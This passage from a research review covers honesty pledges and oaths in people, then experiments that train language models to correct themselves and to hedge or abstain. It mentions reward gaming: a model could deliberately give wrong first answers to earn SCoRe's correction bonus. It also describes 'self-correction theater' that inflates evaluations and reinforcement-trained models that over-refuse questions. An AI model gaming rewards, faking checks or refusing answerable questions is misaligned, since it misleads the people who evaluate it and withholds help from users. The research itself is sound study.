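Friends and relatives can partly check people's own reports of change. In 2021 Mirjam Stieger and colleagues tested a three-month smartphone-app programme with about 1,500 people who wanted to change a trait. Participants reported more change in the direction they wanted than people on a waiting list did. Friends and relatives noticed a change in participants who wanted to increase a trait, such as being organised, but not reliably in those who wanted to reduce one. The self-reported changes persisted three months after the programme ended.

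Participants are less likely to have imagined the change when other people report it too, although a friend who knows that someone is trying to become tidier may look for signs of it. Unlike Hartshorne and May's tests, neither the participants' own ratings nor other people's ratings are records of behaviour.

### Signing for honesty

Experiments on honesty pledges record behaviour, because they give people a chance to make money by lying. They also isolate the effect of a display unusually well, since making a pledge takes a few seconds and involves no practice at being honest.

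Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They reasoned that signing first would make people think about ethics before they answered. In the two laboratory experiments, signing first reduced overclaiming by 1.05 and 0.53 standard deviations, but the experiments had only 101 and 60 participants. Other academic papers cited the finding 345 times, and governments tried to apply it.

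Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included all five original authors, tested the idea in six studies with 5,794 people in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. One study, with 1,235 people, closely repeated the original paper's first laboratory experiment. None found a benefit, and the estimated effects ranged from a reduction of 0.05 standard deviations to an increase of 0.11. The original paper also included a field experiment on car insurance. *Clusterfake*, a post by Data Colada, a group of researchers who investigate suspect data, states that the data from that experiment were fabricated. The journal has since retracted the original paper.

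The failed replications compared signing first with signing last, so they provide little evidence on whether a pledge is better than no pledge. Results on that question are mixed. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) describes a US government trial in which companies that sold to federal agencies had to promise accuracy at the top of an online form. With the promise, the median company reported $445 more in sales, which increased the fees it owed. A pledge on tax forms in Guatemala had no effect, perhaps because it appeared in a pop-up window that people wanted to get past. In one university exam, students who signed a pledge appeared to cheat more, possibly because being asked to sign suggested that cheating was common.

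### Which words work

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to find out how much an oath's wording matters. Participants earned money in a sorting task and then reported their income, knowing that 35% of the reported amount would go to the Red Cross as a tax. They could keep more by underreporting. The researchers knew how much each participant had actually earned.

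The basic oath was "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study". Most of the others added to it or changed a few words. The table gives a selection.

| What the oath added or changed | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Basic oath | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Honesty "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
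| A statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| A statement that dishonest reporting is a form of fraud | 88.2% | 22.2% |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Swearing "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Earning the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Oaths that spelled out the behaviour or the rule worked best, while those that appealed to character, honour or trust did little. Ten of the 21 oaths were reliably better than no oath. None was reliably better than the basic oath once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, so the ranking could change in another study. The scientists who had proposed and selected the oaths were poor at predicting which would work best, and their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07 with the results.

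The way people make a pledge can matter too. In the last of four studies, Peer and colleagues paid 1,505 people for each number puzzle they claimed to have solved, without checking their claims. Before starting, some people promised to report accurately by ticking a box, some retyped the promise word for word, and some made no promise. After 15 puzzles, everyone watched an unrelated five-minute video, then tried 15 more. Some of those who had promised repeated the promise before the second set.

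| Promise | Puzzles claimed, first set | Second set, promise not repeated | Second set, promise repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 41.3% | – |
| Read and ticked | 33.4% | 36.2% | 31.3% |
| Retyped | 28.2% | 29.2% | 28.8% |

By the end of the second set, people who had ticked the box once were claiming almost as many puzzles as those who had promised nothing. The effect of retyping lasted longer, but still only several minutes. Zickfeld and colleagues found that retyping made no reliable difference on average, though it helped with the most effective oath, where people who retyped it reported 92.4% of their income and those who ticked a box reported 86.9%.

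Many people will also swear to something false. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* describes an experiment in which online workers reported how many heads they got in ten coin flips. The researchers asked one group of 685 to swear afterwards that their reports were true, and 69 refused. Of those who refused, 62.3% had reported ten heads, compared with 12.8% of those who swore, so refusing was a sign that a report might be false. But these percentages amount to about 43 people who refused and 79 who swore. In a group of 685, fewer than one person would be expected to get ten heads by chance. Roughly two-thirds of the people who made this almost certainly false claim swore to it.

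### A reminder, a promise or a disposition

An oath might work by reminding people of a rule, by committing them to follow it, or by making them more honest. The results on wording favour the reminder explanation. Telling people exactly what counts as honest in the task helped more than having them describe themselves as honest. One would expect the opposite if oaths worked by changing how people see themselves. The effect of timing also supports the reminder explanation, but only weakly. Zickfeld and colleagues found that people who took an oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task.

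But a reminder can't be the whole explanation. Peer and colleagues found that people who retyped the promise remembered its wording much better, but their better memory didn't account for their greater honesty. Stronger evidence comes from *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026), an experiment in which everyone already had the rule in their instructions.

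The experiment was a game between an adviser and an investor. The adviser saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and was instructed to tell the investor how many had stars. The computer later drew one of the three cards, and the investor made money if it had a star. Advisers made money whenever the investor invested, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Without an oath, only 9.2% of advisers always told the truth over 18 rounds with changing partners. The share was 39.7% when advisers had first sworn to be honest without the investors knowing, and 74.0% when the investors knew about the oath.

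The private oath worked just as well when the researchers paid people in a way that made it impossible to link names to answers. Under those conditions 38.7% of advisers always told the truth, so fear of the experimenters probably doesn't explain the oath's effect. The public oath had a much larger effect, which suggests that it mattered a good deal whether the investor knew about the oath.

Advisers who lied despite taking an oath were also less likely to tell lies that could be exposed. If an adviser claims three stars and the computer draws a blank card, the investor knows that the adviser lied, whereas a blank card after a claim of two stars when there is one could be bad luck. Among advisers who lied at least once, those without an oath falsely claimed three stars in 27.8% of the rounds where they could have, compared with 15.9% after a private oath and 15.0% after a public one. Kingsuwankul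 and colleagues think that oath-takers avoid producing undeniable proof, even for themselves, that they have broken their word. This is plausible, but the oath had already turned many potential liars into truth-tellers, so those who still lied were a different sort of people from those who lied without an oath.

These advisers seem to have felt bound by a promise, which is different from acquiring a disposition to be honest. People who keep an oath may have already tended to keep promises before the experiment, and the oath only gives them a promise to keep. This oath also covered only the length of the experiment. The effect of an oath can also depend on how people are paid. In a separate experiment on groups, Kingsuwankul found that a compulsory oath reduced lying when each member's pay was independent, but had only a marginal effect when members' pay depended on one another.

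None of these oath experiments checked whether people were more honest weeks later, in a situation that the oath did not mention.

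## Fine-tuning experiments on self-critique

Researchers can measure self-correction in a language model more directly than they can measure honesty in a person. They give the model problems with known answers, ask it to check its responses, and count how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

### Copying successful corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve a standard set of maths problems. Whether or not a solution was right, they then told the model that there might be an error in it and asked it to correct the error, if any. Before any training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model spoiled over three right answers for every wrong one it fixed.

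Kumar and colleagues then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own text. In the first, STaR, they trained the model only on cases where it had revised a wrong first answer into a right one. In the second, Pair-SFT, they joined a wrong solution to a separate right solution of the same problem, as if the model had revised one into the other. They also tried adding examples in which both solutions were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

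The table shows the results on 500 new problems, along with those of SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method described below. "Spoiled" and "fixed" are percentages of all problems, and the last column is the percentage of wrong first answers that the model fixed.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Spoiled | Fixed | Wrong first answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
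| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% | 12.1% |
| STaR, with right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 11.3% |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 14.5% |

Before Pair-SFT, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts; afterward, it rose by 1.8. Almost all of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Out of 500 problems, the model fixed only four more wrong answers than before.

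Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why training the model to copy corrections fell short. The first is that the examples contained the original model's errors, but training changed which errors the model made. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own. Systems trained by imitation generally have this difficulty in situations their examples don't cover.

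The second reason is what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse, in which the model settles into a single way of responding. Here it mostly repeated its first answer with few or no edits. The version of Pair-SFT that was also trained to leave right answers alone never fixed or spoiled any answers in the test. A model that used to spoil more answers than it fixed can improve by never changing anything, which requires no ability to find errors.

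### Rewarding the correction itself

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, its behaviour collapsed again. The model could earn the reward either by learning to correct its first answer or by giving a better first answer and repeating it. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

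SCoRe makes the second strategy less attractive. In its first stage, the model earns rewards for its second answer but incurs a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It therefore has to do better on the second attempt than on the first. In the next stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

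A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is a positive number that the developer chooses. If α is 2, fixing a wrong answer adds 2 to the reward, making a right one wrong subtracts 2, and repeating an answer adds nothing. In principle, a model could exploit this by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign of that in the maths results, since the accuracy of first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

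After this training, the model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, whereas the original model's were 11.2 points less accurate. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The model corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers than before (29 of 200, compared with 23 of 237), but that difference could be due to chance.

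The evidence from programming is stronger. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, the 164 problems in HumanEval. The original model fixed about 17% of its incorrect first attempts, the SCoRe model about 32%, and the Pair-SFT model about 10%. Yet when the task was to repair faulty programs written by a different model, Pair-SFT succeeded on 59.8% and SCoRe on 60.6%, so the difference in how well they corrected their own mistakes would not have been apparent from that test alone.

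SCoRe's success depended on the model practising on its own mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues stopped using the model's current first attempts in training, the gain on the second attempt in maths fell from 4.4 points to 0.2. Every test included an instruction to look for an error, so even with the full method, the results show that a model can learn to correct itself when asked but give little evidence about whether it would look for errors unprompted.

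### Planting errors in worked solutions

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for a way to teach self-correction with less. One idea comes from self-driving cars, which can drift out of their lane if they learn only from correct driving. Engineers randomly shifted the camera's view during training and taught the program to steer back.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tried the same thing with worked solutions. A model can compute 1234 × 5678 by multiplying 1234 by each digit of 5678 and adding up the results. One step in the correct solution is 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252. The altered version gives 106,252, as if someone had carried a 1 by mistake. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct sum. Training skipped the wrong sum itself, so the model was trained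 to respond to errors but not to make them.

Wu and colleagues trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights each, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors. To test a model, they cut a solution off just after its first error and let the model continue. These errors were either planted or natural, meaning made by a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions.

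The models had learned to notice planted errors but usually missed natural ones. On Sudoku, a version of Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, a version of Gemma 3 noticed 83% and 20%.

To check whether the natural errors were simply unfamiliar, Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions from each model that contained a natural multiplication error, and generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each. The planted errors included the exact natural error in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Gemma's coverage was 99%, which makes its drop harder to explain by unfamiliarity. They report this check only for multiplication, so unfamiliar errors may explain some of the drop on Sudoku.

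A better explanation is that a model detects the same wrong number more easily when someone else inserted it. A planted error usually falls where the model would have calculated correctly, so it conflicts with the model's own result. A natural error falls where the model's calculation goes wrong, so repeating the calculation may only produce the same wrong number. Similarly, a person who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will spot most errors planted in their sums but will miss that one.

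Qwen2.5 did much better on multiplication than on Sudoku. It flagged 78% of natural errors but fixed only 40%, whereas it flagged 100% of planted errors and fixed 99%. It therefore flagged but failed to fix 38% of natural errors, often writing the same wrong step again. Qwen2.5 probably had more ability to find errors than the other models, because this version specialises in maths and a copy trained only on correct solutions already got 92% of the multiplication problems right.

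The planted errors raised accuracy on Sudoku by about 10 points for two of the three models, but accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points for all three. Larger models might gain more.

### Small models that learned the style

The models in Sadasivan's experiments were also small, with 0.6 to 2.3 billion weights. Larger models produced the 1,085 training examples in four steps: one wrote an enthusiastic answer, a second made it more careful, a third criticised it, and the second combined the results. The examples were meant to teach several dispositions at once, including checking one's work and admitting uncertainty.

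At first the training seemed to work very well. The smallest model's score on HumanEval rose from 14.6% to 29.9%, and its score for handling uncertainty, which another language model assigned, rose by 33.9 points. Sadasivan had drafted a paper around both results before a second check overturned them.

The programming test had cut responses off after 512 tokens. When Sadasivan doubled the limit, the original model scored 36.0% and the trained model 28.0%, so the short limit had mainly lowered the original's score. In the test of uncertainty, the judge had used different instructions for the two models and had treated hedging phrases as a sign of good judgment, whether or not they were appropriate. With identical instructions, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39. Training on the displays had not improved the model, and the displays had made the earlier evaluation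 misleading.

When told that their first answer was wrong, the trained model corrected it 7.5% of the time and the original model 10.5%. The trained model wrote phrases such as "let me reconsider" without fixing more answers, which Sadasivan calls "self-correction theater". In a test of 200 cases, these rates would amount to 15 and 21 corrected answers. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the results are better evidence that the training didn't help than that it did harm.

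The other results are clearer evidence of harm. A model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a revised set of tests. About 89% of the teachers' responses had been essays instead of code, and the model began to answer programming questions with essays about programming. Another model, trained on French cooking, included 37.9% of the facts on a checklist, down from 45.2%, even though its training examples contained the right facts. Sadasivan's explanation is that every example had the same style but different facts, so the style was much easier to learn.

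These experiments are a reason for caution about a low-effort form of training, but they are weak evidence about what larger models can learn from better examples. Sadasivan also compared the trained models with the originals, not with copies trained on the same essays without the self-criticism. Some of the damage may therefore have come from training on the essays in general rather than from the self-criticism.

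### More rechecking, better first answers

Kang and colleagues used larger models and more suitable examples. They had found that over 90% of the rechecking in existing models' maths solutions left the answer unchanged. To see what a model learns from such rechecking, they took long, correct solutions that reached the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off at the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each version.

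The models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Rechecking contributed only 0.3, although it added an average of 5,636 tokens to each response.

Perhaps the examples contained too few real corrections, since most of the rechecking in them confirmed an answer that was already right. Kang and colleagues tested this with about 6,000 problems, each with two solutions, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed right ones. They varied the share of problems for which the model was trained on the correcting solution.

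| Share of examples with a real correction | Llama 3.1 8B: chance that a right answer follows a wrong one | Qwen2.5 7B: chance that a right answer follows a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Training on thousands of examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting wrong answers. This is probably the most direct test of whether training on displays of self-correction instills the ability.

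It is less obvious why training on examples that include rechecking should improve a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model often rechecks an answer by solving the problem in a different way, so longer examples show the student more methods. If so, the rechecking helps the student for a reason that has little to do with self-correction.

Their definition of rechecking may miss some self-correction, because it covers only what came after a model's first complete answer. A model that caught a slip halfway through would get credit for a better first answer instead. But models trained on the longer examples took about as many tokens to reach a first answer as the others did, which suggests they weren't checking much more along the way.

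Rechecking can also be useful even if it rarely changes an answer. Qwen3-8B, an existing model, averaged 84.7% on five sets of maths problems when it could recheck freely, and 80.9% when Kang and colleagues used a detector to stop it at its first answer. The extra checking seems to have cut the error rate by about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%.

Reinforcement learning also mostly improved first answers. In two models that Kang and colleagues tested before and after it, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of rechecking rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. This fits Kumar and colleagues' work, in which reinforcement learning without a special reward for correction had the same result.

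### Copied habits as a starting point

The results so far suggest that examples of self-correction do almost nothing to teach it, but may prepare a model to learn it later. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

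Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of similar size with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either.

They therefore fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. It improved just as much when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the same habits. When the examples instead contained placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. So neither correct answers nor longer responses can explain the improvement.

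Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. If Llama never gives up on a failing approach, reinforcement learning can't train it to give up at the right moment. Once Llama has copied the habit, even clumsily, it will sometimes give up at the right moment and find a solution, and the reward makes that more likely.

This also explains why wrong examples were good enough, since the reward separated useful checks from useless ones. When Llama had copied four habits together from the examples, the reward led it to check and change course more often, but to set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target less often.

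Late in its training, Qwen stopped making comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". It kept trying one solution after another until it found the right one, but without describing what it was doing. Counting only the comments would wrongly suggest that Qwen had stopped checking its work.

Countdown is an unusually favourable case because a player can check a solution by comparing its total with the target. Gandhi and colleagues measured scores and how often each habit appeared, but not the share of errors that a model repaired. Their first examples came from the same game as the test, but a later experiment used ordinary mathematical documents that another model had rewritten as questions, reasoning and answers. Llama again matched Qwen at Countdown when the documents were rich in these habits but improved little when they were not. The habits can therefore carry over from general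 mathematics to the game.

### The words and the order of the steps

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence about which part of the examples of checking might help. The team trained a model with 32 billion weights on 4,618 long maths solutions that contained a lot of reconsidering and checking, then repeated the training with solutions they had damaged in various ways. The table shows selected results, averaged over four sets of maths problems.

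| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Undamaged solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reached a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

A model trained on examples without the phrases that signal reconsidering still improved about two-thirds as much as it did with the original examples. It did not improve when the examples kept those phrases but had their steps in an order that made no sense. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the model used such phrases 45 times as often as before training but scored slightly lower. Models trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there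 was nothing yet to reconsider.

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect. This slightly overstates the result, since replacing every digit at random reduced the score to 2.7%. One of the four tests also had only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points in the table may mean little. But the difference between the effects of removing the words and shuffling the steps is too large to dismiss. A check is useful because of how it relates to the step before it, and shuffling breaks that relationship.

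Their experiment measured accuracy but not whether the model corrected its mistakes, so the gain may have come mostly from better first answers, as it did for Kang and colleagues' models. The result is good evidence that the phrases contribute little, but weaker evidence that the model learned to find its mistakes.

### Selecting and rewarding useful critiques

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, combine copying with rewards. A model first solves maths problems and critiques each of its solutions. The developer then trains the model only on the critiques that reach the right answer, whether by confirming a right solution or correcting a wrong one. This filter removes critiques that sound thorough but miss the error. Because the model critiques its own solutions, it practises on the kinds of mistakes it makes, at least at the start.

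Reinforcement learning follows, with one reward for correct final answers and another for useful reflection. A second language model grades the reflection from 0 to 10 for how accurate, specific and constructive it is. A reflection that labels a wrong step correct or a correct step wrong can score at most 2.

A model with 7 billion weights averaged 58.5% on four sets of problems before training, 61.7% after learning from the filtered critiques, and 65.1% after reinforcement learning. Training it on its own correct solutions instead raised the average only to 59.1%. The full method raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 47.1% to 57.0%, although it had trained only on maths. The critiques raised the average of the smallest model tested, which had 1.5 billion weights, by half a percentage point.

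Wang and colleagues also report that more of the models' reflection became effective, but their measure is flawed. It is the share of all reflection words that appear in responses with a right answer, whether or not the reflection contributed to the answer. If a model writes "wait" ten times in each of 100 responses and gets 40 of them right, its effectiveness is 40%. If it then learns to get 60 right on the first attempt and still writes "wait" ten times in each response, its effectiveness rises to 60% even though its checking hasn't improved.

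A separate test gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues had another model attempt 30 competition problems. It solved 7. They then asked the 7-billion-weight model to critique each solution and give its own answer.

| Critic | Wrong answers fixed, out of 23 | Right answers spoiled, out of 7 | Right at the end, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After learning from filtered critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 |
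| After reinforcement learning as well | 9 | 1 | 15 |

Before training, this critic could solve about 56% of the same problems from scratch, yet only 20% of the answers were right after its critique. It evidently failed to use that ability when critiquing someone else's solution. The training seems to have changed how the critic used its ability more than the ability itself.

This test is still small and uses another model's errors. Pair-SFT did well at fixing another model's errors but got worse at fixing its own, so the test can't settle whether Wang and colleagues' model has learned to correct itself.

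### Guidance on every word

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of on-policy distillation to guide the student model more closely than a reward for the whole response can. The teacher is a copy of the student that can see the correct solution.

In an earlier version of this method, the teacher stayed the same throughout training. Yin and colleagues found that such a teacher was poor at encouraging reconsideration. At the end of a wrong solution, the teacher gave stopping a probability of 94.5%. Where a solution did include reconsideration, the teacher gave the word that began it, such as "Wait", a probability of only 22.0%. They therefore replaced the teacher after every round with a copy of the improved student.

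With an updated teacher, Qwen3-8B's average on four sets of competition problems rose from 19.5% to 65.8%. The same training with a frozen teacher raised it to 48.0%, and ordinary reinforcement learning to only 20.3%. Yin and colleagues made a model trained by the earlier method write more by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, but its average rose only from 30.4% to 30.8%. Adding "Wait" had greatly helped Tsui's models with planted errors, but these models had to find errors they had made themselves.

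The original model probably already had much of the improved model's ability. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Yin and colleagues had switched this mode off. With thinking mode on, the original model averaged 62.1%. The training may have taught the model to do by default something it could already do on request. Such training would have changed its tendencies more than its capacities, which makes the result more relevant to dispositions.

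However, Yin and colleagues don't separate better first answers from better repairs. During training, the probability that the student would stop after a wrong solution fell from 92.6% to 26.3%, and the probability of a word such as "Wait" at points of reconsideration rose from 30.1% to 77.0%. These figures show that the student became more likely to continue, but they don't measure whether it then found the error.

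### Why copying fails alone but can help

Wu and colleagues' Sudoku experiment and Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment seem to conflict. Both used small models, easily checked puzzles and examples of a model noticing its mistakes. But the Sudoku model missed 92% of natural errors, while Llama doubled its Countdown score.

The most important difference is probably that Llama kept practicing after the copying, on thousands of games in which only successful solutions were rewarded. The Sudoku model had no further practice, so nothing in its training distinguished a check that found a natural error from one that missed it. The models and puzzles also differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the same explanation fits Kang and colleagues' finding that more examples of correction didn't raise the rate of correction.

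Reward alone isn't enough either. It can't strengthen a habit that the model never shows, which was the problem with Llama before it saw any examples. It may also improve first answers rather than checking, as happened when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the final result. SCoRe overcame this second problem by giving extra reward for changing wrong answers to right ones. Wang and colleagues addressed both problems by starting with useful critiques and then rewarding useful reflection.

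Such training also depends on the model's ability to find errors. A model that repeats the same faulty calculation whenever it checks will rarely produce a successful correction for the reward to strengthen. This may be why the smallest models gained so little from Wang and colleagues' critiques. It also suggests that developers should teach models to check an answer by a different method from the one that produced it, such as substituting a solution back into the original equation.

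All the successful methods used problems with known answers, so the developer could tell useful corrections from empty ones. This seriously limits their use for instilling honesty or caution, because when a model should hedge also depends on what information it has.

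## Fine-tuning experiments on honesty and caution

Correct hedging depends on what the model knows, so a developer who wants honest caution has to find that out before writing the examples.

### Hedges that match the model's own answers

R-Tuning, an early method, relabels examples in a way that keeps a student model's hedges from reflecting the gaps in its teacher's knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as building examples around the apparent limits of the model's own knowledge.

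Sorting questions into known and unknown is crude, since a model may get the same question right six times in ten. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses hedges of different strengths. In its method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the model answers each of 5,654 trivia questions ten times. For each answer, a program calculates what share of the other nine do not contradict it, then converts that share into a word using a table based on research into the probabilities people associate with hedging words. An answer gets "certain" if all nine are consistent with it, "likely" if six are, and "unlikely" if only two are. The developer then fine-tunes the model on its own answers with these hedges added.

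Eikema and colleagues score each answer by how close its stated confidence comes to the model's consistency:

score = 1 − |confidence expressed − share of the model's answers that agree|

They then average the scores so that every level of consistency counts equally. A model that always sounds certain or hedges at random scores about 0.5, and one that hedges perfectly scores 1. OLMo 2 13B, an openly available model, scored 0.52 before training. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58, but training raised it to 0.78. On two other sets of trivia questions, the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

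The trained model writes its hedge without first answering the question ten times. A model that had learned only the words would score about 0.5, so this one must be able to predict how consistent its answers would be. But the training examples matched hedges to consistency, regardless of whether the answers were true, so a model that names the same wrong film director ten times out of ten learns to call that answer certain.

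A model could also make this prediction fairly well without self-knowledge, by learning which questions are obscure. Most models probably answer questions about obscure films inconsistently.

### Better judgement or more refusals

Instead of hedging, a model can decline to answer. This reduces the number of errors even if the model declines at random. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it declines half of them at random, its wrong answers fall from 40 to about 20, but still only about 60% of the answers it gives are right. That percentage would rise if the model could better judge which questions it was likely to get wrong and declined those.

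Terven and colleagues tested whether training improves judgement in Qwen3-14B. Each question came with a threshold, *t*, and the model's response earned a score:

- 1 − *t* for a right answer
- −*t* for a wrong answer
- 0 for no answer

If the model's chance of being right is *p* and the threshold is *t*, an answer earns *p* − *t* on average, so the model should answer only when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 0.85, a wrong answer cancels out almost six right ones.

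They tried reinforcement learning with this score as the reward, running each of four versions three times. They also left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the selector, to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. A fixed rule showed the user an answer only if the selector's estimate was above the threshold. For comparison, a simpler filter used the untrained model's own confidence in its answer, rescaled to match how often such answers were right.

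The table gives results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, which is a separate dataset from Natural Questions. Refusing more often raises the "no answer" column, while better judgement raises the last column.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were right |
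|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | | | | |
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning, same penalty at every threshold | 31.9 | 14.4 | 53.7 | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty set by the threshold | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 78% |
| Filter using the untrained model's opinion | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 | 77% |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 86% |
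| **Natural Questions** | | | | |
| Original model, told the threshold | 14.8 | 42.3 | 42.9 | 26% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty set by the threshold | 5.1 | 4.9 | 90.0 | 52% |
| Filter using the untrained model's opinion | 3.9 | 6.8 | 89.3 | 36% |
| Trained selector | 5.4 | 4.1 | 90.5 | 57% |

Reinforcement learning did more than make the model refuse. After the better version of the training, the model gave 6.1 wrong answers on TriviaQA, compared with about 11.8 if the original model had withheld answers at random until it gave only 27.6. But the simple filter produced almost the same share of right answers without changing the model. Under the scoring rule, all four versions scored below the filter on TriviaQA, and three scored below a model that never answers. Results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell which version was best.

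The selector did improve judgement. At the threshold of 0.65, it and the filter each answered about 40 of every 100 TriviaQA questions, but the filter got 9.2 wrong and the selector 6.6. On Natural Questions, however, the selector was wrong so often that refusing every question would have scored higher at either threshold. A check of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the computer had marked wrong, but correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

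Terven and colleagues give one reason reinforcement learning may struggle here. Their method reinforces responses that score above others to the same question. With a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The difference is 1 in both cases, so a model that never declines gets the same training whatever the threshold. The penalty for guessing matters only if the model already declines sometimes, just as Llama had to try checking its work before reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit.

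Training improved the selector's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The caution came from the fixed rule outside the model, and the model that wrote the answers was as likely to guess as before.

### Following a stated rule

A model that understands when to be careful should answer less often when mistakes have worse consequences. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. Moon prompted each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold, and explained how it would be scored.

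The wording of the prompt had far more effect than the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point, and in the wrong direction. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were being careful, when they were mostly responding to the suggestion that they could abstain. (A later section describes models that answer "I don't know" for another reason, because training has led them to act as if they were incapable.)

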